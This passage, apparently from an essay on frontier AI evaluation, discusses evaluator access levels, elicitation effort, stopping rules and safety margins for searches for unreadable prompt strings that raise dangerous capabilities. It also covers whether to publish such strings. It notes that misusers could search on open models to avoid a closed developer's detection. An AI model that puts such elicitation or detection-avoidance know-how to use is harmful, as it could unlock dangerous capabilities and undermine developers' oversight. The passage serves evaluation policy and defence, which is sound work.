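Developers can carry out every step on their own models, but outside evaluators can carry out only the steps the developer allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds the probabilities of output tokens and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data. White-box access adds gradients and full access to activations.

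Black-box access is therefore enough for readable prompts, random strings and simple searches such as TAPruning. The protocol's other methods need grey-box or white-box access. Evaluators who can't fine-tune have the most reason to search for strings, because they have no other way to estimate what the search might miss, but they also have the least efficient search methods.

Evaluators also have limited time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That minimum is enough for the programming example, but not for 38 days of agent runs. The Code also calls for internal and external teams to have access, where appropriate, to gradients, raw outputs and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

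Giving evaluators more access creates security risks. For example, they may be able to work out details of a model's architecture from its token probabilities, and a leak of their fine-tuning data could help people misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend interfaces that let evaluators use some of the deeper methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For a string search, the developer could run the evaluator's program and return only the best strings and their scores. The evaluator would have to trust that the developer ran the program correctly, or ask for logs that a third party could check.

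### Matching effort to likely misusers

Even with full access, evaluators could always try another prompt. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes measuring what a model could do with about as much elicitation effort as a motivated bad actor would use. It describes more effort than that as probably too conservative, and a poor use of resources for safety. But it acknowledges that further improvement is always possible, and that the right amount of effort "remains an open question".

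The EU Code treats the likely misuser's abilities as a minimum. UK AISI points out that these people vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computers, so evaluators need to decide which of them to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to scale elicitation to the resources of relevant actors, using methods that include prompt optimization and fine-tuning. The assessment gives the developer 75% on this point and recommends more detail on the resources it assumes those actors have.

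Unreadable strings complicate this comparison because finding one takes far more effort than using one. A search might cost $100,000, but anyone can paste the result into a chat window. If people are likely to share strings, evaluators should match the search resources of the best-equipped group that might look for one, even if they are mainly worried about individuals with few resources.

However, a search also needs a way to score thousands of attempts. Software can score programs, but an expert or another model would have to judge laboratory procedures, and an unreliable judge would steer the search toward answers that only look good. String searches therefore seem a more realistic threat for cyber capabilities than for biological ones.

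How the developer releases the model also matters. Anyone who downloads the weights can search for strings privately, but searching through a closed model's service would take thousands of similar requests, which the developer might notice. To avoid being noticed, a person would have to search on an open model and hope that the string also works on the closed one.

### When to stop

METR's guidelines include a stopping rule for ordinary elicitation. Evaluators should first fix all the spurious failures on the development tasks. They can stop once they have dealt with every other major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, once they have dealt with the five most important. This rule doesn't work for string searches because they don't show why a string helps.

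One alternative is to stop searching when doubling the number of attempts no longer raises the score on separate tuning tasks by enough to affect the decision. Suppose the best string adds 2 points after 2,000 attempts and 3 points after both 4,000 and 8,000. Further searching is unlikely to matter if the model is 15 points below the threshold, but if it is 1 point below, evaluators may do better to apply the stronger safeguards than to keep searching. Scores can also level off before the search finds a much better string if partly correct strings score no better than wrong ones. A trial on a locked model could reveal this problem.

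### Safety margins for untried prompts

Any stopping rule leaves prompts that nobody has tried, so the decision needs a margin. The EU Code requires signatories to include one when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and names under-elicitation as something it should take into account. In simple terms, a model stays below a threshold τ only if

S + e + m < τ

where S is the best score in the final test, e the statistical margin of error, and m an allowance for better elicitation in the future. Suppose S is 58%, e is 6 points and τ is 70%. If m is 4 points, the total is 68% and the model stays below the threshold. If m is 10 points, the total is 74% and it doesn't.

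The average gain from unreadable strings would be a poor guide to m, because other improvements can be much larger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. A margin of a few points would not have covered that increase. The paper concludes that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

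*Safety Cases* (2024) is less pessimistic about models that are far from dangerous, such as GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe with any prompt or scaffold. A large enough margin below the danger threshold can make a similar argument strong for other models, but the argument gets weaker as models improve and the room for a margin shrinks. Some developers express the margin as training compute or months of progress instead of points on a test, so that they have time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. They also don't have to guess how many points an unknown prompt might add.

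A string search can justify a smaller allowance only for the kind of prompt it tested. If evaluators search thoroughly for 20-token strings and find nothing, they have less reason to worry about short strings, but not about new tools and scaffolds.

### Whether to publish strings that work

Publishing a string that improved a dangerous capability would let other researchers check the result, but it would also give misusers all they need. Researchers need the exact string to repeat the experiment, since changing one token may remove the effect. Misusers could copy the string directly, whereas they would still have to build a better scaffold from a published description.

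Evaluators could describe the search method in general terms and publish its budget, the string's length, and the scores with and without the string. They could share the string only with the developer, the relevant authorities and independent reviewers. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar restrictions, including redaction and confidentiality agreements, for other hazardous details in evaluation reports.

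The EU Code already provides a way to do some of this. Signatories must describe to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a string was in the prompt during the evaluation, it would normally appear in the samples. When independent evaluators test a model after its release, the Code lets the developer delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

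The delay would give a developer time to block the string, but other searches may find substitutes, as they did in the 2023 trojan contest. So the developer might also need safeguards that work whatever the prompt, such as checking the model's output.

Researchers have much less reason to keep strings secret if they improve scores on harmless tasks. Publishing these strings with the random strings, the failed searches and the full results would let other researchers test whether the gains hold on new tasks and newer models.
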